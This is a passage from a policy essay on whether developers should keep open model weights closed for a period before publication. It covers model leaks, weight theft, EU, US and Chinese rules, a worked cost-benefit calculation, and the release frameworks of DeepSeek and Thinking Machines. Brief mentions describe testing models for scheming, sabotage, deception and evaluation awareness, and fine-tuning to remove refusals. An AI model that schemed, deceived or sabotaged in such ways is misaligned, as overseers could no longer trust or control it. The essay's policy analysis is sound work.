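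In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before distributing LLaMA. The leak did not lead Meta to control its next model more tightly. In July, it published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

LLaMA was too weak to be very dangerous by current standards, so we can learn more from the case about secrecy than about harm. Meta had also given approved users the weights. If a developer instead keeps the model on its own servers and only answers users' requests, dishonest users have much less to pass on.

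A Mistral model also leaked in January 2024, when an employee of a customer with early access put a compressed copy online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and said the copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help a developer identify which partner leaked a file, but the developer still can't recall the file.

### Keeping the weights secret until publication

The simplest precaution is to let outside testers access the model through an API. Testers who need to alter the weights can work on the developer's own machines, where the developer can stop them from copying the file. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes similar terms for the US government's reviews of closed models. The models stay in high-security environments, detailed logs record who uses them, and employees have limited access. A developer could adopt the same terms for a model whose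 weights it plans to release.

Outsiders may also break in. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting hardware flaws. They did not think any company could yet withstand attacks by the most capable states. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also lists theft of weights as a risk and traces it to flaws in chips, in the software that schedules computing jobs and in the networks that connect data centres.

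During a closed period, a developer needs to protect the weights as if it might keep them closed permanently. The period is supposed to leave the developer free not to publish at all, and a leak takes away that choice. This protection costs much more than most two-week delays would seem to justify, since a company that is certain to publish in two weeks has little reason to spend heavily on preventing a theft that would give the thief only two weeks of early access.

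A duty to keep the weights secure, with penalties for carelessness as well as for early publication, would be easier to enforce than a rule that punished only deliberate publication. Under the narrower rule, a developer that didn't want to wait could leak the weights and blame a partner or a hacker, and the regulator would have to prove intent.

### Rules in the European Union

None of the main rules in Europe, the United States or China requires a developer to keep a model closed for a set time before publishing its weights.

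| Rules | What they ask of a developer that publishes weights | A closed period is |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tests and risk reduction, if the model has systemic risk | Absent |
| EU Code of Practice | More detailed steps for the same models, for companies that sign | Encouraged, as one option |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing | Absent |
| California's SB 53 | A public report on the largest models, no later than release | Absent |
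| China's framework 3.0 | Non-binding advice on risks and prohibited uses | Absent from the advice on open source |

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, exempt most models published under a free and open-source licence from technical documentation requirements. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

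This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10^25 calculations, a level that leading models now exceed. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the European rules, the developer of an open model with systemic risk must evaluate it, test it with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act sets no waiting time, but it also requires the developer to reduce systemic risks, so a company that found a serious danger could break the law by publishing the model anyway.

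These duties begin when a company first offers the model in Europe, even if it does so only through an API. A closed period doesn't postpone them, so the company should have finished its main tests before the closed period starts.

The exemption also requires an open-source licence. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if some users have to obtain a separate commercial licence. Mistral Large 4 has such a condition, so Mistral could not rely on the exemption even if the model posed no systemic risk. The same is probably true of Z.ai, because its security review for large hosts also seems too restrictive.

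The voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to recommending a closed period. It lists safety measures that companies can choose from, including access in stages, and one of its examples is not offering the weights for download at first. Companies that sign must protect the weights of a model with systemic risk until they publish or securely delete them, unless a more capable model is already available to download. Mistral was among the first to sign the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was on the initial list of signatories.

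The Act allows the Commission to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to withdraw a model. Withdrawing an open model does little once people have copies, so the threat of a fine has to deter the company before it publishes the model.

### Rules in the United States

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024, after President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study the question. In its comment to the agency, OpenAI suggested that the developer of a dangerous model might warn operators of critical infrastructure, or offer the model only through a limited API, before releasing it widely. OpenAI compared this to the temporary secrecy around newly found software flaws.

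In July 2024, the NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish open-weight models.

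The US government became more cautious about AI in 2026. In May, it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. At the start of June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. Officials finished the framework by early August, but the White House would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders know about it from people who attended briefings.

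The framework reportedly covers closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk. A developer can give such a model to the government for up to 30 days before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that officials want models that are nearly ready to launch, but have not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Open models are exempt, and the framework explicitly does not restrict them after release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering whether to include them.

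Even if they did, the 30 days would not be a closed period as Gipiškis and colleagues defined it. Government specialists would study the model before ordinary customers could use it. The specialists could test whether the model can build a browser attack, but they would not discover accidental harms or unexpected uses, because there would be no users to observe.

Oddly, the exemption means that the government reviews models a company could still switch off, but not models that nobody will be able to recall. One defence is that open-weight models usually trail closed ones by several months, so officials may already have seen a similar ability in an American model. They would then know roughly what the open model can do, but not how easily people can remove its safeguards.

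US officials also have economic reasons for the exemption. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wants to support American open-source AI. He thinks regulation would strangle innovation and would be "obsolete 48 hours" after the government finished writing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

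A rule requiring a waiting period could be simpler than Cairncross's objection suggests. A ban on publishing a model's weights within a certain number of days of launch could stay the same even though the tests would have to change as models improve. The definition of which models the ban covers would be harder to keep current.

State laws don't require a closed period either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. They must publish a report on the model by the day they release it, whether through an API or as downloadable weights. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they assess catastrophic risks, and can face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

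An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by prohibiting developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This could have forced some developers to withhold weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### Rules in China

TC260 released version 3.0 of its advisory AI safety governance framework on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). When the previous version came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, noted that it was not binding but might preview future standards and regulations.

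The new framework acknowledges that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models, whose safety rules outsiders can't easily inspect. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on stronger rules about risk disclosure, prohibited uses and responsibility for security. The measures they list don't include a waiting period.

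Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. These rules apply to services, so a company that only publishes model weights may not have to follow them. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

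China's leaders still favour open models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, though he also warned about the technology's rapid progress. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests limits may now be necessary.

Some people in China's AI industry seem to agree. HK01's *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*, a commentary reprinted from an account run by the state broadcaster, defends Chinese open models at length against American criticism. But it also reports a proposal from people who work on AI policy, under which developers would open basic abilities to everyone, assess dangerous abilities before release and control access to those with high risks. The proposal would be compatible with a closed period, but it is not government policy.

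Outsiders might struggle to check how well a Chinese developer had used a closed period. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that companies in China must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai has since removed its ledger of flaws found with GLM-5.3 from its website, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. The US also has no comprehensive federal rule requiring public disclosure.

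### GPT-5.6 and Fable 5

The US government can restrict a closed model quickly, as it showed in June 2026. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic abruptly disabled both models for all users, according to a Reuters report published by TechCentral. A likely reason is that the company could not reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals.

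Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. It lifted the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after the original order.

On 26 June, OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without needing an order. It gave access only to a small group of partners, whose details it shared with the authorities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI also said this level of government involvement should not become permanent. It announced the public launch less than two weeks later. By then the Commerce Department had reportedly approved the launch after further tests, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

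Both cases suggest that the US government can make a large American developer wait even without a law that requires it. A company that depends on government goodwill and knows an order may follow can find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. However, neither case was a closed period before publication, because neither company planned to release the weights.

If Fable 5's weights had already been public on 12 June, an order to Anthropic would have achieved much less. The government could have told Anthropic to close its service, pressed Hugging Face to delete its copies and tried to stop American cloud companies from hosting the model. These steps would have cut off many businesses, but a foreign intelligence agency with its own copy could have kept using the model. US export rules also generally exclude information already public, so the government might have needed a different law.

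A government would have a better chance of enforcing a closed period if it acted before the weights were published, though the developer could challenge its order in court. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls that prevented him from publishing encryption software online. A panel of federal appeal judges agreed in 1999 that his source code was protected speech, but the court withdrew the decision to rehear the case. No court has settled whether model weights, which people can't read as they read source code, are protected speech.

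### Do rules bind only the law-abiding?

A required closed period would apply to the company that trains the model. Criminals mostly depend on others to publish a leading model because they can't train one themselves. If honest developers wait, criminals have to wait too, unless they can steal the weights. Critics object that a closed period would burden only honest companies because criminals ignore rules, but this overlooks criminals' dependence on those companies.

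Few companies can train such a model. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI made most of the open-weight models discussed so far, and all of them have offices, investors and paying customers that a government can reach. OpenAI proposed in 2024 that only models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more to develop should need an assessment for catastrophic risks. A similar threshold for closed periods would exempt universities and small companies.

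Limits based on the cost of training can miss models built on existing ones. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by improving an already public base, and another group might make a similar improvement without paying to train a model from scratch. European law partly deals with this by treating a company that significantly changes an existing model as the developer of a new one. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the changes took more than a third of the computing used to train the original, but a dangerous improvement might take much less.

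The objection is much stronger against rules that apply after publication. Some US officials have considered restrictions on open-weight models, and HK01's commentary says nearly 200 founders of American start-ups wrote to the government to oppose a ban on Chinese ones. A ban would make honest companies give up models they rely on, while attackers could keep their copies. It might reduce harm from a faulty model that many businesses used, but it would do little to prevent deliberate misuse.

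### What can a government do about foreign developers?

Borders are a more serious problem because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, saying the voluntary US framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A mandatory US rule would have the same limit, because it could delay OpenAI's next open-weight model while Moonshot published a similar one.

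The EU AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in Europe, including foreign companies, but the Commission would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no European business. A developer can also exclude Europe in its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4, published in April 2025, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, but this could not stop someone there from obtaining a copy.

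Foreign governments have more influence over developers that want customers abroad. Europe could, for example, allow Z.ai to sell API access there only if it kept the weights of its most capable models closed for an agreed period. This might work on a company that earned a lot in Europe, but it would have little effect on one that sold mainly in China or published its models for prestige.

Hosting platforms, which Tse and colleagues consider one of the main remaining points of control after publication, could also refuse to host a leading model until its developer had completed a closed period. Hugging Face is an American company, so US or European authorities could pressure it. But a Chinese developer could use ModelScope, a platform run by Alibaba, or put the files on its own website. Hosts could probably help more with leaks, provided they deleted stolen files within hours.

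A contract with early testers is more useful than a licence, which comes with the published weights, when the closed period is already over. The contract can forbid testers to share the model and set a large penalty for doing so. This may not prevent a leak, since LLaMA leaked despite Meta's terms. To enforce the penalty, the developer must also be able to prove who leaked the model.

Only the Chinese government can reliably make Chinese developers wait, so a rule covering both China and the United States would need some understanding between the two governments. Each government already worries about the other's models. China's state security minister has warned that advanced American models could threaten the country's critical infrastructure, and US officials have been debating what to do about Chinese open weights.

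Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called for global rules on AI, with the United Nations in the main role. Its spokesman said no country or company could find effective solutions alone, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. After the summit, the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two governments. These contacts are useful, but they are far from an agreement on when companies may publish weights.

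The delay required by such an agreement would be easy to verify, because anyone can see when a developer starts selling a model and when the weights appear online. It would be much harder to check whether the developer had tested the model seriously, or had quietly given the weights to its own government. The two countries could therefore begin by requiring the same minimum delay, even if they couldn't agree on tests. Neither seems likely to do so for now, since the US government exempts open weights from its reviews and the Chinese government sees them as an advantage for Chinese industry.

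## What should decide when the closed period ends?

No government sets the length of a closed period, so each developer must decide what will end it. Z.ai and Mistral each announced an end date when they launched their models. A developer could instead set a condition, such as a safety test the model must pass before the company publishes the weights.

A fixed date reassures customers, but it commits the company before it has seen the results. A simple calculation shows how much this matters.

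### What a wait is worth

Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring benefits worth V but would also have a probability p of enabling a grave harm of size H. The expected value of publishing now is then V − pH.

Waiting costs c a week, because researchers and users get the weights later. In return, if the weights are dangerous, there is a chance d that the developer finds out during a wait of t weeks and withholds them. It then prevents the harm but also gives up the benefit, for a gain of H − V. The chance that the weights are dangerous and the developer finds out is p·d, so compared with publishing now, waiting adds

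p·d·(H − V) − c·t.

This example uses invented numbers, not estimates for any real model. With V = 100, H = 5,000 and p = 0.02, publishing now is worth 100 − 0.02 × 5,000 = 0, because the expected harm equals the benefit. A two-week wait subtracts 1 per week. If the developer's chance of finding the danger, d, is 30 percent, waiting adds 0.02 × 0.3 × 4,900 − 2 = 27.4. If d is only 1 percent, waiting adds 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, and the developer would do better to publish at once. Waiting and publishing now are equally good when d is about 2 percent.

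In this example, even a fairly poor search justifies a two-week wait. But the developer can't measure d directly, because it depends on how much misuse appears in the logs and how hard the developer tries to make the model dangerous in its own tests. A third week is worthwhile only if it raises d by more than about one percentage point. A developer that runs its most promising tests first will eventually reach a week that adds less than this. The loss from each week of delay may also grow as the wait gets longer.

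A closed period that reveals no problems is still evidence that the weights are safe, and the evidence is stronger when d is higher. With d at 30 percent, two weeks without a problem lower the chance that the weights are dangerous from 2 percent to about 1.4 percent. With d at 1 percent, they lower it only to 1.98 percent. Publication makes sense if the remaining chance is below V/H, which is 2 percent here. A condition for release is in effect an attempt to check whether the chance is that low, although no developer knows the true values.

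If a company will publish on a fixed date whatever it finds, d is zero, because d includes only the dangers that lead the company to withhold the weights. The company bears the burden of waiting but gains nothing from it, at least in this calculation.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If testers wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless models as dangerous, the lost benefits average 0.98 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.9, and the gain in the first example falls from 27.4 to 22.5. Waiting is still worthwhile, but a developer whose testers flag harmless models much more often could lose more from false alarms than from the delay.

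### How rivals and defenders change the answer

H is the marginal harm of this release, so it is smaller if a rival has already published a comparable model or if defences have improved. The table repeats the calculation for different values of H, with the other invented numbers unchanged.

| Situation | H | Value of publishing now | Added by waiting if d = 30% | Added by waiting if d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
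| Original example | 5,000 | 0 | 27.4 | −1.02 |
| Better defences halve the harm | 2,500 | 50 | 12.4 | −1.52 |
| A rival has published a similar model | 500 | 90 | 0.4 | −1.92 |
| The model helps with a weapon that nobody can defend against | 50,000 | −900 | 297.4 | 7.98 |

The rival's model would probably reduce V as well, since users could download it instead. The table doesn't include this effect, so it makes publishing after a rival does look somewhat too attractive.

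Even a fixed delay can be worthwhile if defenders use the time to reduce H. In the example, a two-week delay has a cost of 2, which defenders would offset by reducing H by at least 100, or 2 percent. This is the best argument for what Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but nobody knows whether defenders achieved that much in the time.

The last row shows how the formula can mislead. Waiting adds 297.4, but publication after the wait is still worth 297.4 − 900 = −602.6 on average, while keeping the model closed for good is worth 0, so the developer shouldn't publish even after two clean weeks. To justify publication, the search would have to find about 90 percent of such dangers, and no developer has shown that its tests can do this.

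The disagreement about staged release is largely about p and H, which nobody can measure. Developers that have written down conditions for release therefore mostly base them on the abilities of other companies' models, which they can observe.

### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on the systemic risks of its models. According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), the company describes the policy as an internal framework. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI.

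DeepSeek assigns each new model a level for each of these risks by comparing it with existing models. The business journalist 刘 (2026) describes the levels in detail in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the safety assessments that apply to it |
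| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models behind controlled access | DeepSeek also compares the risk with its red lines, applies strict safeguards and gets approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | The committee approves, and the analysis shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, which DeepSeek records internally |

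The red lines are the limits beyond which DeepSeek considers a risk unacceptable. If an L3 model doesn't have the required margin, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports. The first two options are more dependable, because it is very difficult to remove an ability in a way that further training can't reverse.

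According to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026), DeepSeek approves its online services and the publication of weights separately, so permission to offer a model through the API does not include permission to publish it. This is the most useful rule for a closed period because a model could stay on DeepSeek's servers for as long as the evidence required. The news site IT之家 reports that DeepSeek has to consider a staged release for L2 models, though it apparently doesn't have to choose one.

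DeepSeek also tests models without the filters around its online service. 刘 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe this as a requirement for every model whose weights DeepSeek may publish, while IT之家 lists it only under L2. Either way, this is better than testing the product as ordinary customers see it. But the model's trained refusals still work when the filters are off, and none of these reports mentions fine-tuning the model to remove them or to add dangerous skills, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

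DeepSeek assesses what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work. For example, 刘 distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is sensible for a hosted model but less reassuring for published weights, because other people can change a model's inclinations with a little training.

A model's level can also fall when other companies release stronger open-weight models. Suppose DeepSeek used ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks, and its new model scored 40 percent. At the end of July 2026 the best open-weight score was 32.2 percent, so the model would have been L2 for hacking. A month later GLM-5.3 had raised the best score to 54.4 percent, and the same model would have been L1, which needs no committee approval. As with any rule based on marginal risk alone, many small increases in risk can therefore add up.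 The red lines could guard against this if they stay fixed, but the reports mention red-line analysis only for L2 and L3.

The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says it may also invite outside experts when necessary. Some members will have good reasons to want the release to go ahead. 刘 doubts more generally that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

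But withholding its strongest models could also help DeepSeek commercially. The business magazine Inc. Russia points out that companies could become more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud services. DeepSeek might therefore lose less by refusing to release them than its reputation for openness suggests. Customers who must keep data on their own machines would lose more, though they could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot.

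Outsiders may find it hard to tell how well the system works. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks internally, and that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not publish their findings. The new policy makes the rules more visible, but the evidence for an L3 decision would still be internal. Exame notes that DeepSeek has not yet said that any particular model will stay closed.

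### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is advice to developers in general, although three of its eight contributors work at Z.ai. In it, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. If the risk is broadly acceptable even from altered copies, including copies that no longer refuse requests, the model is green and the developer can publish it. A yellow model is tolerable only with further precautions, such as a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or an API while the developer evaluates the weights. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release.

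The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society can withstand the damage. To measure what the model enables, Tse and colleagues ask what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights with fine-tuning, which is a much stricter test than switching off the filters.

The fourth factor, called societal resilience, has roughly the same effect as a lower H in the calculation. The same weights can be too dangerous to release today and acceptable in a year if, for example, companies fix their software faster or suppliers of made-to-order DNA check every order. Under this framework, a closed period can therefore end because society has become more resilient, even if the model is unchanged.

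Tse and colleagues want developers to simulate the ways people might alter the model and to give auditors full access to the weights. The amount of scrutiny would depend on how the model compares with closed ones. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the model's training, tools or form of release. Mistral would have needed to do this with Mistral Large 4, which it kept training while testers used the preview.

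The framework covers what to test more thoroughly than DeepSeek's published rules do, but it is less definite about what should happen next. It relies on a "holistic judgment" of the four factors rather than separate pass marks, so two careful teams could easily put the same model in different zones. It also gives no measurable point at which a developer can move a yellow model from the API to a public download.

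Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as a practical example. They write that Z.ai published the weights only once the safety evaluations and preparations were complete, citing Z.ai's announcement of 14 August, two weeks before the weights appeared. The announcement is evidence of what Z.ai intended, but not of what the evaluations found or whether a bad result would have changed anything. The framework doesn't assign GLM-5.3 to a zone, but a green rating would have required Z.ai to accept the risk from copies with no refusals.

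### Thinking Machines and Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines Lab published the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in the summer of 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company explains that its release decisions depend on whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" around it is ready. Readiness includes how quickly organisations can patch their systems or notice an attack, and how good the available defensive tools are.

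The company proposes to widen access in steps, through a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. At each step it would choose the most open option the evidence supports. It acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that every expansion of access also admits more possible misusers. It also wants to move through the stages quickly, because lessons about defence can go out of date.

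Readiness is a good condition in principle because it addresses H directly. For a model like GLM-5.3, a developer could promise to wait until maintainers had repaired most of the serious flaws the model had found. But that could take years if maintainers repair them as slowly as they have repaired the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported.

After testing Inkling, Thinking Machines concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its internal tests covered weapons and hacking, other kinds of misuse, and harmful requests made through text, images or sound in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models. The company also had the models fine-tuned to find out how dangerous they could become.

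Four outside organisations tested Inkling before deployment. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to elicit dangerous skills in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested whether the model would scheme, commit sabotage or notice that it was being evaluated. Tse and colleagues leave the risks Apollo tested for out of their list because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes those risks worse.

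This is a wider range of outside testing than Z.ai has described for GLM-5.3. But Thinking Machines says the Inkling models are not the most capable at the frontier, so they were likely to pass a comparison with other open-weight models. The company recognised that this comparison was not sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make existing dangers easier to exploit. The case shows that a company can complete a fairly broad assessment before release, but it doesn't show what Thinking Machines would do with a model that failed.

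### Who could stop a release?

All three approaches leave the final decision to the developer. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that outsiders can't verify whether a developer has followed its own framework or whether the framework works. It compares Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged as a possible aid to making weapons, with an updated R1, which did better on general benchmarks and whose weights DeepSeek published. The report acknowledges that those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the two companies had found different levels of danger or had different standards.

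The report proposes tiers in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that greater openness is safe. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer might have to present a safety case, a structured argument that links precise safety claims to evidence. The report describes formal international standards as preferable but too slow to write.

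Most models could still be open to everyone under this system. If a model above the danger threshold had clear scientific value, researchers could apply for approval to download the weights, much as they apply for health data from UK Biobank. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. The comparison with UK Biobank is only partly reassuring, because LLaMA leaked within a week from a programme that also approved researchers individually. According to the report, some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

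| Approach | Who decides | What evidence outsiders get | Whether they can check before publication | Whether a bad result could stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A committee of its own staff for L2 and L3 | A summary of the rules, while the L3 record stays internal | Only if DeepSeek invites them | Yes at L3, but nobody has seen it happen |
| Tse and colleagues | The developer | Test data and technical reports, if it follows the advice | Yes, if it gives auditors full access | Yes in the red zone, but the developer chooses the zone |
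| Thinking Machines Lab | The company | An account of the tests and the names of outside testers | Four organisations tested Inkling | Yes in principle, but Inkling was likely to pass |
| *Beyond the Binary* | The developer, under standards set with safety institutes | Documented test methods and possibly a safety case | Yes, through the institutes | Yes, if governments enforce the standards |

The Chinese government may eventually take part of the decision away from companies. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China is moving towards a system in which developers freely publish models with basic abilities, the state reviews the most advanced ones, and the most sensitive stay inside the country. A state review could stop a release more reliably than a company committee could, but it would serve the state's interests, which may include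 keeping a useful hacking model for itself. A model intended only for domestic use would have to stay under controlled access, because a public download can't be limited to one country.

### Setting conditions before the results arrive

If developers had to prove that a model was safe before publishing it, they might never publish a capable one. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. After extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

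The calculation suggests a more practical standard: the remaining chance of grave harm should be small compared with V/H. The developer can publish a model whose worst likely use is spam unless its tests find a serious problem. For a model that might help with a biological weapon, V/H is tiny, and the developer should keep the weights closed unless it has strong evidence against the danger. DeepSeek's rules are similar in that L1 models need only pass the relevant assessments, while L3 models stay closed unless DeepSeek can show a safety margin. But DeepSeek sets the level by comparing abilities, so the burden of proof doesn't depend directly on how bad the harm could be.

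Developers also need to settle what counts as a bad result before they see any results. Zhang proposes that they specify the imagined attacker in advance, just as medical researchers register how they will analyse a trial. His scheme covers the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Otherwise, a developer that got an alarming result could decide that the test had assumed an unrealistically skilled attacker.

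Some thresholds may be too sensitive to publish because publishing them would reveal which steps towards a weapon matter most. A developer could give these to an outside auditor before testing begins, and the auditor could later report publicly whether the model stayed below them. This would have removed some of the doubt about OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds for gpt-oss.

A developer can set conditions for release without leaving customers waiting indefinitely. It could promise to announce a decision on a certain day, rather than to release the weights, and to give its main results and reasons. If it needed more time, it would have to explain which test was unfinished and set another date. It could still invent reasons for delay, but it would have to defend them in public. Customers would know from the start that the developer might not release the weights, so they would have less reason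 to build a product that depended on them.

Even a well-written condition may fail when a lot of money is at stake. Zhang notes that AI companies' safety policies are largely untested and might not hold under pressure. There are some signs that companies will accept delays. According to 刘, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. But Anthropic can still sell access to that model later. A company that refuses to publish promised weights also disappoints its users, perhaps while a rival offers them something similar. An outside body with the power to refuse release would make the condition more credible, provided it had access to the weights and enough staff to test them before the decision was due.
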